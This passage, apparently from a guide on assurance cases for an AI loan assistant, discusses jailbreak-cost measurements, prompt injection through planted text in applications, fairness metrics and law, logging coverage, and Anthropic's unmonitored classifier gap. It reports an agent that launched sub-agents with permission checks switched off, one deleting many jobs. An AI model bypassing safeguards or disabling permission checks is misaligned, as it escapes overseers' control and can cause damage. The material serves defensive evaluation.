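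The ranking is more reliable than the dollar figures, which depend on the assumed attacker. For hacking requests to Grok 4.5, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives a cost of $24. The technical report gives $206 for an attacker who screens attacks cheaply and then confirms that one is reliable, and $954 for one who tests every attack in full. The attacker's skill also matters, since only 6.3% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal, compared with 77% of those the expert guided.

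The $14,000 figure largely reflects how far the team searched. The same lower bound appears wherever the search found nothing, including for biology requests to the two weaker models, so it can't be used to tell which of the strongest models is better defended.

Some successes may have gone uncounted, because the automated judge missed 23.6% of those that human reviewers confirmed. If it misses successes evenly, an attack must really work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology it missed a third, so even an attack that always worked would score about 67% on average and usually fall short of 75%. This could help explain why the random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. It probably doesn't explain the clean results for Claude and GPT in other fields, because reviewers found no successful attack in 200 randomly chosen responses from slightly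 older versions.

Timm and colleagues left a larger gap by excluding attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which would have cost too much to run at this scale. The methods they excluded include an automated technique, announced by the UK AI Security Institute in February 2026, that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Their 1,500 attacks produced no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which the Institute's experts had broken in six hours, although OpenAI had updated its safeguards between the two tests.

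A model with a clean result in FAR.AI's test can still score badly on another measure. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra. These figures cover only the model's own refusals. FAR.AI tested the service that customers use, which may include further safeguards, and counted only attacks that worked on most requests.

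### Time to detect and repair

Testers keep finding ways past defenses, so it matters how quickly a developer notices and stops a successful attack. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one.

Fixes also need their own evidence. After the Institute broke GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, but the Institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. According to CybersecAsia, when Amazon researchers found a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5, Anthropic temporarily withdrew the model worldwide following US export controls, then restored it with a classifier that it says blocks that exploit in over 99% of cases. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, someone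 who could make 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The 99% figure therefore has to be judged alongside any limits on repeated attempts, and it provides little evidence about other exploits.

The lender expects about 1,000 planted instructions a year, or nearly three a day, and tolerates five changed decisions a year. If all attackers switched to a text that always worked, they would reach that limit in less than two days. The lender could measure how quickly it responds by having someone submit unannounced test applications with planted text and recording how long staff take to notice the text and to install a fix that also stops reworded versions.

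### Wording the claim

The lender's original claim was that planted text does not change decisions. No number of failed attacks can establish that. The revised claim, with its tolerance of five changed decisions in 1,000 attempts, allows a success rate of 0.5%. The 300 clean attempts don't support this either, because a rate just below 1% would mean almost ten changed decisions a year. The lender needs about 600 attempts without a success, and could then write:

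- **Claim:** With the current version and the filter on, planted text will change an average of no more than five decisions a year.
- **Evidence:** Three testers, who knew the lending rules and could practise on the underlying model, made 600 attempts with different planted texts over four weeks and changed no decision.
- **Assumptions:** Attackers will make about 1,000 attempts a year and will succeed no more often than the testers did.
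- **Supporting claim:** If a new attack starts to work, staff will detect and stop it within one day.

The assumption about attackers' success is the weakest part, because the testers stopped after four weeks and attackers can keep trying. A reviewer could challenge it by hiring a more skilled team or giving the same testers another month.

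## Fairness: measuring differences between groups

The lender's third claim is that it treats creditworthy applicants from different groups alike. Suppose it examines 2,000 recent applicants, half from group A and half from group B. Assume for now that it knows which of them would repay a loan.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Creditworthy applicants | 650 | 600 |
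| Creditworthy applicants approved | 585 | 480 |
| Other applicants approved | 15 | 30 |
| Approval rate | 60% | 51% |
| Creditworthy applicants declined | 10% | 20% |
| Other applicants approved, as a share of all others | 4.3% | 7.5% |
| Approved applicants who are creditworthy | 97.5% | 94.1% |

The lender could judge these figures by any of three common criteria. The selection-rate ratio compares how often each group gets a loan:

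approval rate of B ÷ approval rate of A = 51% ÷ 60% = 0.85

Equal error rates require the lender to make each kind of mistake equally often in both groups:

false-decline rate = creditworthy applicants declined ÷ all creditworthy applicants

false-approval rate = other applicants approved ÷ all other applicants

Calibration applies to a score. If the assistant gives each applicant a probability of repaying, the score is calibrated when, for every value s,

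P(creditworthy | score = s, group A) = P(creditworthy | score = s, group B) = s

About 80 of every 100 people who score 80% repay, whichever group they belong to. For an approve-or-decline decision, the nearest equivalent is the share of approved applicants who are creditworthy.

The lender's claim is about creditworthy applicants, so the false-decline rate fits it best. The claim is false by that measure, because the lender declines creditworthy applicants in group B twice as often as in group A.

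### The four-fifths rule

A ratio of 0.85 nevertheless passes the four-fifths rule, the best-known numerical test of discrimination. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the enforcer of American law against job discrimination, and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. Agencies generally took a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The rule was a rough guide for hiring and promotion, and was never a limit for lending. The EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind it on 8 December 2026, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* (2026).

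The ratio is easy to compute because it doesn't depend on who is creditworthy, but that also means the lender could improve it without treating anyone better. If the lender approved 90 more people in B, none of whom could repay, the ratio would rise to 1.00. The 120 creditworthy people it had declined would still have no loan, and the 90 would be left in debt.

The result also depends on whether the lender compares approvals or refusals. If it approved 98% of one group and 92% of another, the ratio of approval rates would be 0.94, well above four-fifths. But it would refuse 2% of the first group and 8% of the second, a rate four times as high.

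### When nobody knows who would have repaid

The lender can't fill in the table from its own records, because it never learns whether the 400 people it declined in A and the 490 in B would have repaid. The false-decline rate in B could be anywhere from zero, if none of the 490 was creditworthy, to 51%, if all of them were.

The lender could find out by lending to a random sample of the applicants it would have declined. With 100 from each group, it should expect about 16 in A and 24 or 25 in B to repay. That would put the false-decline rate at roughly 6% to 14% in A and 14% to 25% in B. But about 160 of the 200 loans would go unpaid, which harms the borrowers as well as the lender. The lender could restrict the experiment to small loans for people who only just missed approval, but the results might not hold for larger loans or weaker applicants.

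Independent reassessment is cheaper and puts nobody into debt. Loan officers reassess a random sample of declined applications without seeing the assistant's recommendation or the applicant's group. This measures whether the assistant applied the lending rules correctly, not whether the applicants would have repaid. If the rules undervalue income from several part-time jobs, and more people in group B earn their living that way, the officers and the assistant will make the same mistake. Credit records can provide a partial check by showing whether declined applicants repaid loans they got elsewhere, but this covers only applicants whom another lender accepted.

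The lender can compare rates of serious reading errors between groups without repayment data, because it already has people reread documents to find those errors. In the earlier example, 40 of every 10,000 applications with photographs had a serious error. Even if everyone in group B sent photographs, that would affect about 4 applicants in 1,000, far too few to explain 120 wrongful declines. The lender should look for the cause in its rules or in how the assistant applies them.

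It also needs to know which group each applicant belongs to. If it guesses from names and addresses and misclassifies 10% of each group, the measured false-decline rates will be about 11% and 19%, so the gap will look smaller than it is.

### Why the criteria conflict

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared error rates between black and white defendants for COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Among defendants in one Florida county who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that its scores were about equally predictive for both groups, a property close to calibration. In ProPublica's data, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants labelled higher risk did reoffend.

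Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why both sides could be right about the numbers. In the lender's terms, let p be the share of a group that is creditworthy (its base rate), m the false-decline rate, f the false-approval rate and v the share of approved applicants who are creditworthy. Per applicant, the lender approves p(1 − m) creditworthy people and (1 − p)f others, so

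v = p(1 − m) ÷ [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

Solving for f gives

f = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × (1 − m)

If two groups have the same v and the same m but different base rates, the first factor differs, so f must differ. The main exception is a lender that never approves anyone who would default, in which case v is 1 and f is 0 for both groups.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, reached a similar result for scores. Let y be the average score of creditworthy applicants and x the average score of the others. If the score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate:

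py + (1 − p)x = p, so x ÷ (1 − y) = p ÷ (1 − p)

If x and y are the same in both groups, the left side is too, so the base rates must be equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, where every creditworthy person scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

Equal approval rates also conflict with equal error rates. If p is the share of a group that is creditworthy (its base rate), m is the share of creditworthy applicants the lender rejects, and f is the share of other applicants it approves, then the group's approval rate is p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f. When m and f are the same in both groups, the approval rates differ by the difference in base rates multiplied by (1 − m − f). They are equal only if the base rates match or the lender approves creditworthy applicants at the same rate as others.

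The size of the conflict depends on how far apart the base rates are. In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If the labels had been equally predictive and had missed the same share of reoffenders in each group, the false-alarm rate would still have been about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The lender's base rates are 65% in A and 60% in B. If it matched A's false-decline rate in B, and 97.5% of approvals were good in both groups, the false-approval rates would be 4.3% in A and 3.5% in B. The difference in base rates therefore makes a gap of less than one percentage point unavoidable, which doesn't justify declining 20% of creditworthy people in one group and 10% in the other.

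### Choosing among them

Defenders of calibration argue that error rates can differ between groups even when a lender treats equal risks equally, such as by using the assistant's calibrated scores to approve everyone with at least a 90% chance of repaying.

| Estimated chance of repaying | Applicants in A | Applicants in B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 600 | 480 |
| 60% | 0 | 100 |
| 20% | 400 | 420 |

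The lender declines 80 of the 650 creditworthy people in A (12%) and 144 of the 600 in B (24%), although it uses the same cutoff for everyone. It could narrow the gap by approving the 100 people in B who score 60%, but about 40 of them would fail to repay. A lower cutoff for B alone would also make group membership part of the decision, which may be illegal discrimination.

But the lender refused loans to 60 creditworthy people in B because it couldn't tell them from the other 40, and it chose what information to collect. A calibrated score can also conceal deliberate discrimination. If a lender ignored everything it knew about applicants in B and gave them all a score of 60%, the score would still be calibrated, and the lender would decline them all.

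The lender could refer the 100 uncertain applicants to a loan officer, who would ask for more documents, and neither side needs to oppose this. If the officer identifies 50 of the 60 creditworthy applicants among them, the false-decline rate in B falls from 24% to about 16%. Better information would also help with the original 2,000 applicants. Among those, the lender makes both kinds of error more often in B, and lowering the cutoff for B would reduce wrongful declines but add to the wrongful approvals.

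Selection rates deserve more weight when the record of who repaid is suspect. If earlier lenders charged people in B higher interest, some will have defaulted because of it, and a lower base rate in B partly reflects how lenders treated them. Error rates calculated from that record would make the effects of the higher interest look like a trait of the borrowers.

The false-decline rate is the natural metric for the lender's claim. The false-approval rate should be reported with it, to show whether the lender reduced false declines by lending carelessly. As with a threshold, the lender should choose these metrics before it sees the results.

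### Small groups

Suppose the lender found the same percentages in samples of different sizes. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals.

| Applicants in each group | Selection-rate ratio | Gap in false-decline rates, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 0.83 to 0.87 | 9 to 11 |
| 1,000 | 0.79 to 0.92 | 6 to 14 |
| 100 | 0.66 to 1.09 | −2 to 22 |

Even with 1,000 applicants in each group, the lender can't be confident that the true ratio is above 0.8. With 100 in each, it can't tell whether B fares better than A or much worse. These ranges also assume that the lender knows which applicants were creditworthy. If it had to estimate this from an experiment on declined applicants, the ranges for false declines would be wider. *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning* (2018) argues for reporting intervals like these instead of a single value.

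A small sample can therefore make an unfair system look acceptable. Suppose the lender claims that the false-decline rate in B is less than 5 points higher than in A, and then finds a rate of exactly 10% in both. With 1,000 applicants in each group, it can rule out a gap of more than about 3 points, which supports the claim. With 100 in each, it can rule out only gaps of more than about 9 points, which doesn't support the claim, even though the lender could truthfully report "no significant difference" with either sample.

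Dividing people more finely makes this worse. Two sexes, four age bands and five ethnic groups make 40 combinations, so 2,000 applicants spread evenly would put 50 in each. If the lender tested each combination against the rest at the usual 5% level, it should expect about two false alarms even if it treated everyone alike. It could collect several years of decisions, or use the alarms only to choose which groups to test again on fresh data.

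### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, requires employers to publish selection-rate ratios if they use software that plays a substantial part in hiring or promotion decisions. They must obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell applicants that they use such a tool. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* calls the law one of the first in the world to require an independent audit of algorithms for bias. Auditors compare groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these, but may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The law sets no minimum ratio, and auditors don't have to compare error rates.

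In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers, and the students found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. An employer that publishes nothing may be breaking the law, may have no such tool, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. Employers have wide discretion over that decision, and outsiders can't tell which explanation applies.

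Almost all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. This is weak evidence that hiring tools in the city select groups at similar rates, because an employer that gets a ratio of 0.6 has a strong incentive to decide that the law doesn't cover its tool.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for enforcing the law. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches where the department had found one. The department had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose that they used AI or didn't post an audit, according to a comptroller's newsletter reposted by 100 Percent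 Bronx (2025). The department has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

### Disparate impact in American law

In American law, "disparate impact" means that a practice appears neutral but harms one group more than others. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims in 1971, in a case about an employer that required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for jobs that needed neither. In 1991, Congress added the idea to Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main law on job discrimination.

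A disparate-impact claim under Title VII has three steps. The worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity between groups. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. A low selection-rate ratio is relevant to the first step but does not settle the other two.

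Since 2025, federal agencies have been giving up this approach. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional. The office argued that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions by race to avoid it. Its example is the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters did better on it. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that discarding the results was unlawful discrimination. A lender would invite the same objection by setting a separate cutoff for each group, but collecting better information from everyone would be legally safer.

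Under the opinion, a disparity matters only as a sign of likely intentional discrimination, and an employer only has to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out that the opinion does not have the force of law, so employers can still face disparate impact claims. The EEOC had already stopped investigating such claims, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*.

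The December vote to rescind the guidelines also leaves Title VII unchanged. When the EEOC announced the plan in July, National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) noted that private plaintiffs and state agencies could keep bringing claims. Employers lose an officially accepted method of proving that a selection test is job-related, though courts may still find that method persuasive.

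The federal change goes further in lending, which has its own statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from the regulation that implements the Act, effective 21 July 2026. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). It now holds that the Act does not authorise disparate impact claims, but Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will agree.

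Some states and cities are moving the other way, by requiring bias audits of hiring software or enforcing their own disparate-impact standards. National Law Review therefore advises employers to keep collecting and analysing workforce data, and to keep records showing why they chose a selection test, because they may need them in court.

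## Compliance: measuring whether controls and procedures are in place

The lender's fourth claim is that its required controls (the identity check, the saved record and the officer's review of declines) operate on every application. The lender mostly has to count records to test this claim, which makes it look like the easiest of the four to test, but the accuracy of the count depends on how well the lender knows which records should exist.

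### The usual indicators

| Indicator | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Systems inventoried and assessed | Systems with a finished risk assessment ÷ AI systems in use | Staff use systems that nobody has registered |
| Decisions logged | Decisions with a complete record ÷ all decisions | The total comes from the log itself |
| Time to close findings | Days from an auditor's finding to a confirmed fix | The average leaves out findings that are still open |
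| Time to report incidents | Hours from the incident to the report | The clock starts only when staff notice the incident |
| Completeness of evidence | Required documents that exist and match the current version ÷ documents required | A document can be present and current without supporting the claim |

Suppose the lender has assessed 19 of the 20 AI systems on its register, or 95%. If staff also use five tools that nobody registered, the true share is 19 of 25, or 76%. To find those five, the lender has to look outside the register, such as in software purchases and network traffic.

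The average time to close a finding has a similar weakness. If staff close nine findings in ten days each and leave a tenth open for 300 days, the average is still ten days. The lender should also report the age of its oldest open finding.

The measured length of an incident depends on whether the count starts when the breach begins or when the company learns of it. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that gives software access to its models. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the access had been open for several weeks. The 90-minute figure measures how fast staff responded but leaves out the weeks the company was exposed.

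Some of this checking can be automated. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) describes systems in which engineers write legal and safety requirements as machine-readable rules, and software blocks the release of any new model version that lacks the required evidence. Their review of 44 studies found many such designs but fewer tests under realistic working conditions. The 44 are a rough sample, because the two people screening the studies often disagreed about which ones qualified. A rule can confirm that a test report exists and contains a high enough score, but someone still has to judge whether the test was good.

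### Existing, operating and reducing harm

Organisations often confuse the claims that a control exists, that it operates and that it reduces harm. Each claim needs its own evidence, as the loan officers' reviews show.

| Claim | Evidence the lender could offer |
| --- | --- |
| The review exists | A written procedure, and a screen in the software where officers record their decisions |
| The review operates | Records showing that an officer opened the documents for each recommended decline before the applicant got an answer |
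| The review reduces harm | A test of how many wrong recommendations officers catch |

If officers overturn 1% of recommendations to decline, the assistant may rarely be wrong or the officers may rarely check its work. To find out, the lender could slip 200 trial applications into the officers' queue, each with a misread income that led the assistant to recommend declining a creditworthy person. If officers catch 60, their review stops about 30% of such mistakes, give or take about six percentage points. The lender could still truthfully report that officers had reviewed every decline, even though officers missed most of the planted errors.

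A control can also work well in tests but not operate everywhere. The lender's filter for planted text might remove 95% of planted instructions whenever it runs, but that figure does not apply to documents that reach the assistant by a route without the filter.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures that govern how an organisation uses AI. To meet the standard, the organisation must assess the risks and impacts of its AI systems, choose controls, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside certification body then checks the management system and samples records to see whether staff follow it.

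The certificate covers the organisation's management system, within a stated scope. It does not certify that any particular model is accurate, secure or fair. For the lender, a certificate would support the claim that someone is responsible for reviewing declines and that the lender checks whether reviews happen. It would be weak evidence that reviews happen on every application, and even weaker evidence that officers catch mistakes.

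### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so its duties would apply if the lender used the assistant on customers in the EU. A company that develops a system and sells it or puts it to use under its own name is a "provider". A company that uses somebody else's system is a "deployer" and has fewer duties.

- **Accuracy.** Under Article 15, a high-risk system must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The provider must state the accuracy level and the metrics in the instructions for use.
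- **Logging.** Under Article 12, the system must be able to record events automatically. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, although banks and similar firms follow the record-keeping rules of financial law.
- **Monitoring after sale.** Under Article 72, the provider must have a plan for collecting and analysing data on how the system performs in use. Article 73 requires it to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them and sooner for deaths.

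The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties to systems like the lender's from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, with a latest start date of 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. The lender should therefore take its deadline from the Act's current consolidated text.

Article 12 covers whether the system can keep logs, which may be true even when logging is switched off. The 15-day limit starts when the provider becomes aware of an incident, so a provider that takes a year to notice one can still report it on time. The lender therefore needs its own indicators of how complete its logs are and how quickly it notices incidents.

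### Where the missing 2% are

Suppose the lender logs 98% of its 100,000 decisions, leaving 2,000 without a record. The 98,000 logged decisions are a good guide to the other 2,000 if the missing records are scattered at random, but the missing records may all come from one source.

| Channel | Applications | Decisions logged | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Website | 75,000 | 75,000 | 100% |
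| Branches | 20,000 | 20,000 | 100% |
| Broker A | 3,000 | 3,000 | 100% |
| Broker B | 2,000 | 0 | 0% |
| All channels | 100,000 | 98,000 | 98% |

Broker B might send applications through an older connection that doesn't save the assistant's output. Suppose it also sends poor photographs of payslips, and the assistant makes serious errors on 3% of these applications, or 60 in total. If the logged applications contain 49 serious errors, their error rate is 0.05%, half the lender's limit. But the true total is 109, which puts the overall rate above the limit of 1 in 1,000 and makes the lender's first claim false.

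The consequences for security can be worse, because attackers may choose the channel. Suppose the filter doesn't run on Broker B's applications either. In the earlier example, 1,000 planted instructions arrived each year, the filter removed 95% and the assistant obeyed 10% of the rest, so about five decisions changed. If the attacks are spread evenly across applications, leaving 2% of applications unfiltered raises this to about seven. If every attacker learns to use Broker B, about 100 decisions change.

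A random audit of 100 applications from all channels could miss the problem, because there is a 13% chance that none comes from Broker B. An auditor who instead takes 25 from each channel will see the gap. The lender should also break down coverage in other ways that could expose a harmful gap, such as by loan size, assistant version and whether staff have special permissions.

The lender also needs a count of applications that doesn't depend on the log. If the assistant's log supplies both the records and the total, Broker B's applications are missing from both, and measured coverage is 100%. The lender could compare the log with the application numbers in its accounts. It could also send a dummy application through every channel each morning and check that a record appears.

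Monitoring coverage can vary widely within one company. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), one monitor of Anthropic staff's AI use examined 25% of the most consequential actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other traffic in which models used tools, and about 0.02% of the rest. If an agent took ten harmful actions and the monitor sampled them independently, it would have a 94% chance of examining at least one at the 25% rate, but only a 2% chance at the 0.2% rate.

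Some activity was not monitored at all. In one such case, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because of the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company has since extended monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

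### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while restarting a unit. The liquid escaped through a vent stack, and the vapour caught fire and exploded. Fifteen people died and about 180 were injured.

An independent panel set up by BP and led by James Baker reported in 2007 that BP had mistaken improving personal-injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety at its American refineries. Process safety means preventing leaks, fires and explosions. In *A literature review on safety performance indicators*, written for the Dutch public health institute, Bellamy and Sol (2012) summarise the panel as finding that BP's indicators had failed to reveal the poor management of process safety that led to an accident.

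Most workplace injuries come from events such as falls and cuts, which have different causes from explosions. American firms usually report injuries per 200,000 hours worked. Suppose a refinery has 40 injuries in 4 million hours, a rate of 2. It installs handrails and issues better gloves, and the rate falls to 1. Over the same period, the share of safety valves overdue for inspection rises from 2% to 20%. The lower injury rate accurately reflects that fewer people are getting hurt, but it doesn't show that an explosion has become more likely.

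After the accident, the US Chemical Safety Board called for an industry standard on process-safety indicators. The American Petroleum Institute published one, Recommended Practice 754, in 2010. Its four tiers of indicators range from serious releases of material to failures in routine work. The lower tiers are leading indicators and usually supply more data because their events happen more often. The lender could build a similar set of indicators.

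| Tier | At a refinery | At the lender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A leak with serious consequences | A misread document leads to a loan the borrower can't repay |
| 2 | A smaller leak | A misread document leads to a wrong decision that staff correct before it does harm |
| 3 | A near miss that a safety system had to stop | An officer catches a wrong recommendation before any decision |
| 4 | Overdue inspections or incomplete training | Overdue tests, or a channel without logs |

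The new indicators are more closely related to explosions than injury rates are, but Bellamy and Sol found that research had not yet established significant quantitative relationships between such indicators and major-hazard outcomes. They recommend choosing indicators with a causal link to the hazard and using the limits of safe operation to justify each tolerance.

They also advise looking for new indicators when the existing ones always meet their targets. If the lender's records show an officer's sign-off on 100% of declines for three years, that may be because the software prevents anyone from closing a case without clicking a button. The lender would learn more from the share of planted mistakes that officers catch.

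### Eleven months without a classifier

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) disclosed a much larger gap than the lender's missing 2,000 records. Anthropic protects its more capable models with classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers in real time and block help with biological weapons. From their introduction in May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers didn't block anything on the platforms where contractors talk with the models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges.

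The cause was a flag meant only for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have caught. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic plans for.

Several routine indicators could have looked healthy throughout. A count of classifier alerts would have been zero for these platforms, just as it would if nobody had asked anything harmful. Anthropic also had evidence about how well the classifiers worked, from a programme described in its February 2026 risk report. More than 100 hackers a month tried to get past them, for rewards of up to $45,000. But those attacks tested the classifiers where they were running, so they couldn't reveal which platforms lacked them.

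The same report listed people whom Anthropic had exempted from the classifiers: up to 10,000 at a life sciences company, government users with security clearances, and a few hundred others. The public list omitted the 50,000 contractors because Anthropic had not thought of the feedback platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic had also given less priority to offline monitoring, which checks traffic afterwards, because it hadn't found the results useful enough to act on. An offline check that covered these platforms and didn't depend on the flag might have found the gap sooner.

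Anthropic had reported in August 2025, while the gap was open, that it had earned ISO/IEC 42001 certification for its AI management system. The certificate could still have been correct, because the standard doesn't require an auditor to test every route into a model. But a customer who took it as proof that the safeguards were running everywhere would have been mistaken.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search the contractors' side of the conversations for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read all of the other 62 and a random 30 of the 378. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

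This is reassuring, but the check was least thorough where a malicious contractor could most easily have hidden. Anthropic acknowledges that a vendor could probably have hired an attacker for red-teaming, which would have made harmful questions look like part of the job. A check of 30 of the 378 transcripts found no misuse, but at 95% confidence, up to about 9% of the 378 could still contain it. The review also depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged the relevant conversations.

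Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and building a biological weapon would probably take weeks or months of help. Mowshowitz objects that someone stuck on a single step could benefit a lot from one answer. Anthropic had conceded in its February report that it couldn't be confident on this point.

In February, Anthropic rated the risk that its models would contribute to a catastrophe with known types of chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". It now says the risk at that time was one step higher, at low. Anthropic had found no evidence of harm, but the discovery suggested an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The August report also raised the rating for misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour by the models themselves, from very low to low. Anthropic attributed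 this separate change to recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

If the lender discovered that Broker B's decisions had gone unlogged for a year, it would likewise need to repair the connection, reread a sample of those 2,000 applications, correct any earlier report that relied on the 98%, and check whether other channels used the same old connection.

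## Combining the indicators into one case

The lender now has evidence on each of its four claims, but its board must make a single decision about whether to put the assistant into use. The case's top claim is that the assistant will achieve its intended outcomes, within its scope, without unacceptable risks. The lender still has to explain how the four sets of results support that claim.

### Four ways to combine results

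Suppose staff convert the results in each area to a score out of 100. Performance gets 95, security 60, fairness 90 and compliance 98. The security score means the assistant resisted six of the ten types of attack that testers tried, and the compliance score means 98% of decisions have a complete record.

| Method | What the board receives | Result for the lender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dashboard | The four scores | No verdict, so each board member forms their own |
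| Weighted score | One number and a pass mark of 80 | Pass |
| Minimum levels | A pass or fail in each area, also at 80 | Fail, on security |
| Argument | Reasons why the four claims, if true, make the top claim true | Fail, because the security claim is false, and perhaps for other reasons |

With equal weights, the scores average 85.75. A low score reduces the geometric mean (the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together) more than it reduces the average, but here the geometric mean is about 84, which also passes. If the other scores stayed the same, security could fall to 37 before the average dropped below 80, and to 49 before the geometric mean did. If security had more weight and the other three scores shared the rest equally, the weighted average would fail only once security's share rose from 25% to about 42%.

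The weights in a combined score set how much a gain on one indicator offsets a loss on another. With equal weights, ten more points for fairness make up for ten fewer for security, even though treating two groups more alike does nothing to stop a fraudster. A weighted score is more useful for choosing between two versions of the assistant that both meet every minimum.

A uniform minimum of 80 is also too crude, because each indicator's minimum has to come from the claim it supports. An assistant that resisted eight of the ten types of attack would pass, and attackers would use the other two. Compliance passes with a score of 98, although the lender claims that its controls operate on every application and has no record for 2,000 of them.

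Zhao (2026), in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, proposes software that applies such minimums automatically. Each test result becomes a machine-readable record of the property, the metric, the value, the test conditions and the exact version of the component tested. In one example, the software blocks the release of a system that answers questions from retrieved documents unless the system has certified data, a retrieval score above 0.90 and a jailbreak-resistance score above 0.95.

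Zhao also gives rules for working out a system's score from the scores of its parts. If two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on each answer, a seemingly cautious rule is to give the pair the lower score, but this can overstate the pair's robustness. Suppose each score is the share of attacks that the model withstands, and the pair withstands an attack only when both models do. The pair then withstands between 40% and 60% of attacks, so 0.6 is the best case.

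The overall claim can also be false even when every indicator meets its minimum level. In Zhao's example, a system's truthfulness depends on accurate data and good retrieval. Both may be necessary, but a system could find the right passage in accurate data and still misreport it. The case therefore needs an argument that the listed conditions are enough.

A reviewer of the lender's case would ask whether the assistant could do unacceptable harm even if all four claims were true. It could if the lending rules let people borrow more than they can repay, because an assistant that read every document perfectly would then approve unaffordable loans. The lender needs a fifth claim about its rules, or a narrower top claim that excludes them.

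The argument should also include a record of which claims depend on the same facts. The missing 2% of records lowers the average by only half a point. But those records all belong to Broker B, whose photographs the assistant often misread and whose documents bypassed the filter, so the gap also casts doubt on the performance and security results.

### The dispute over net risk

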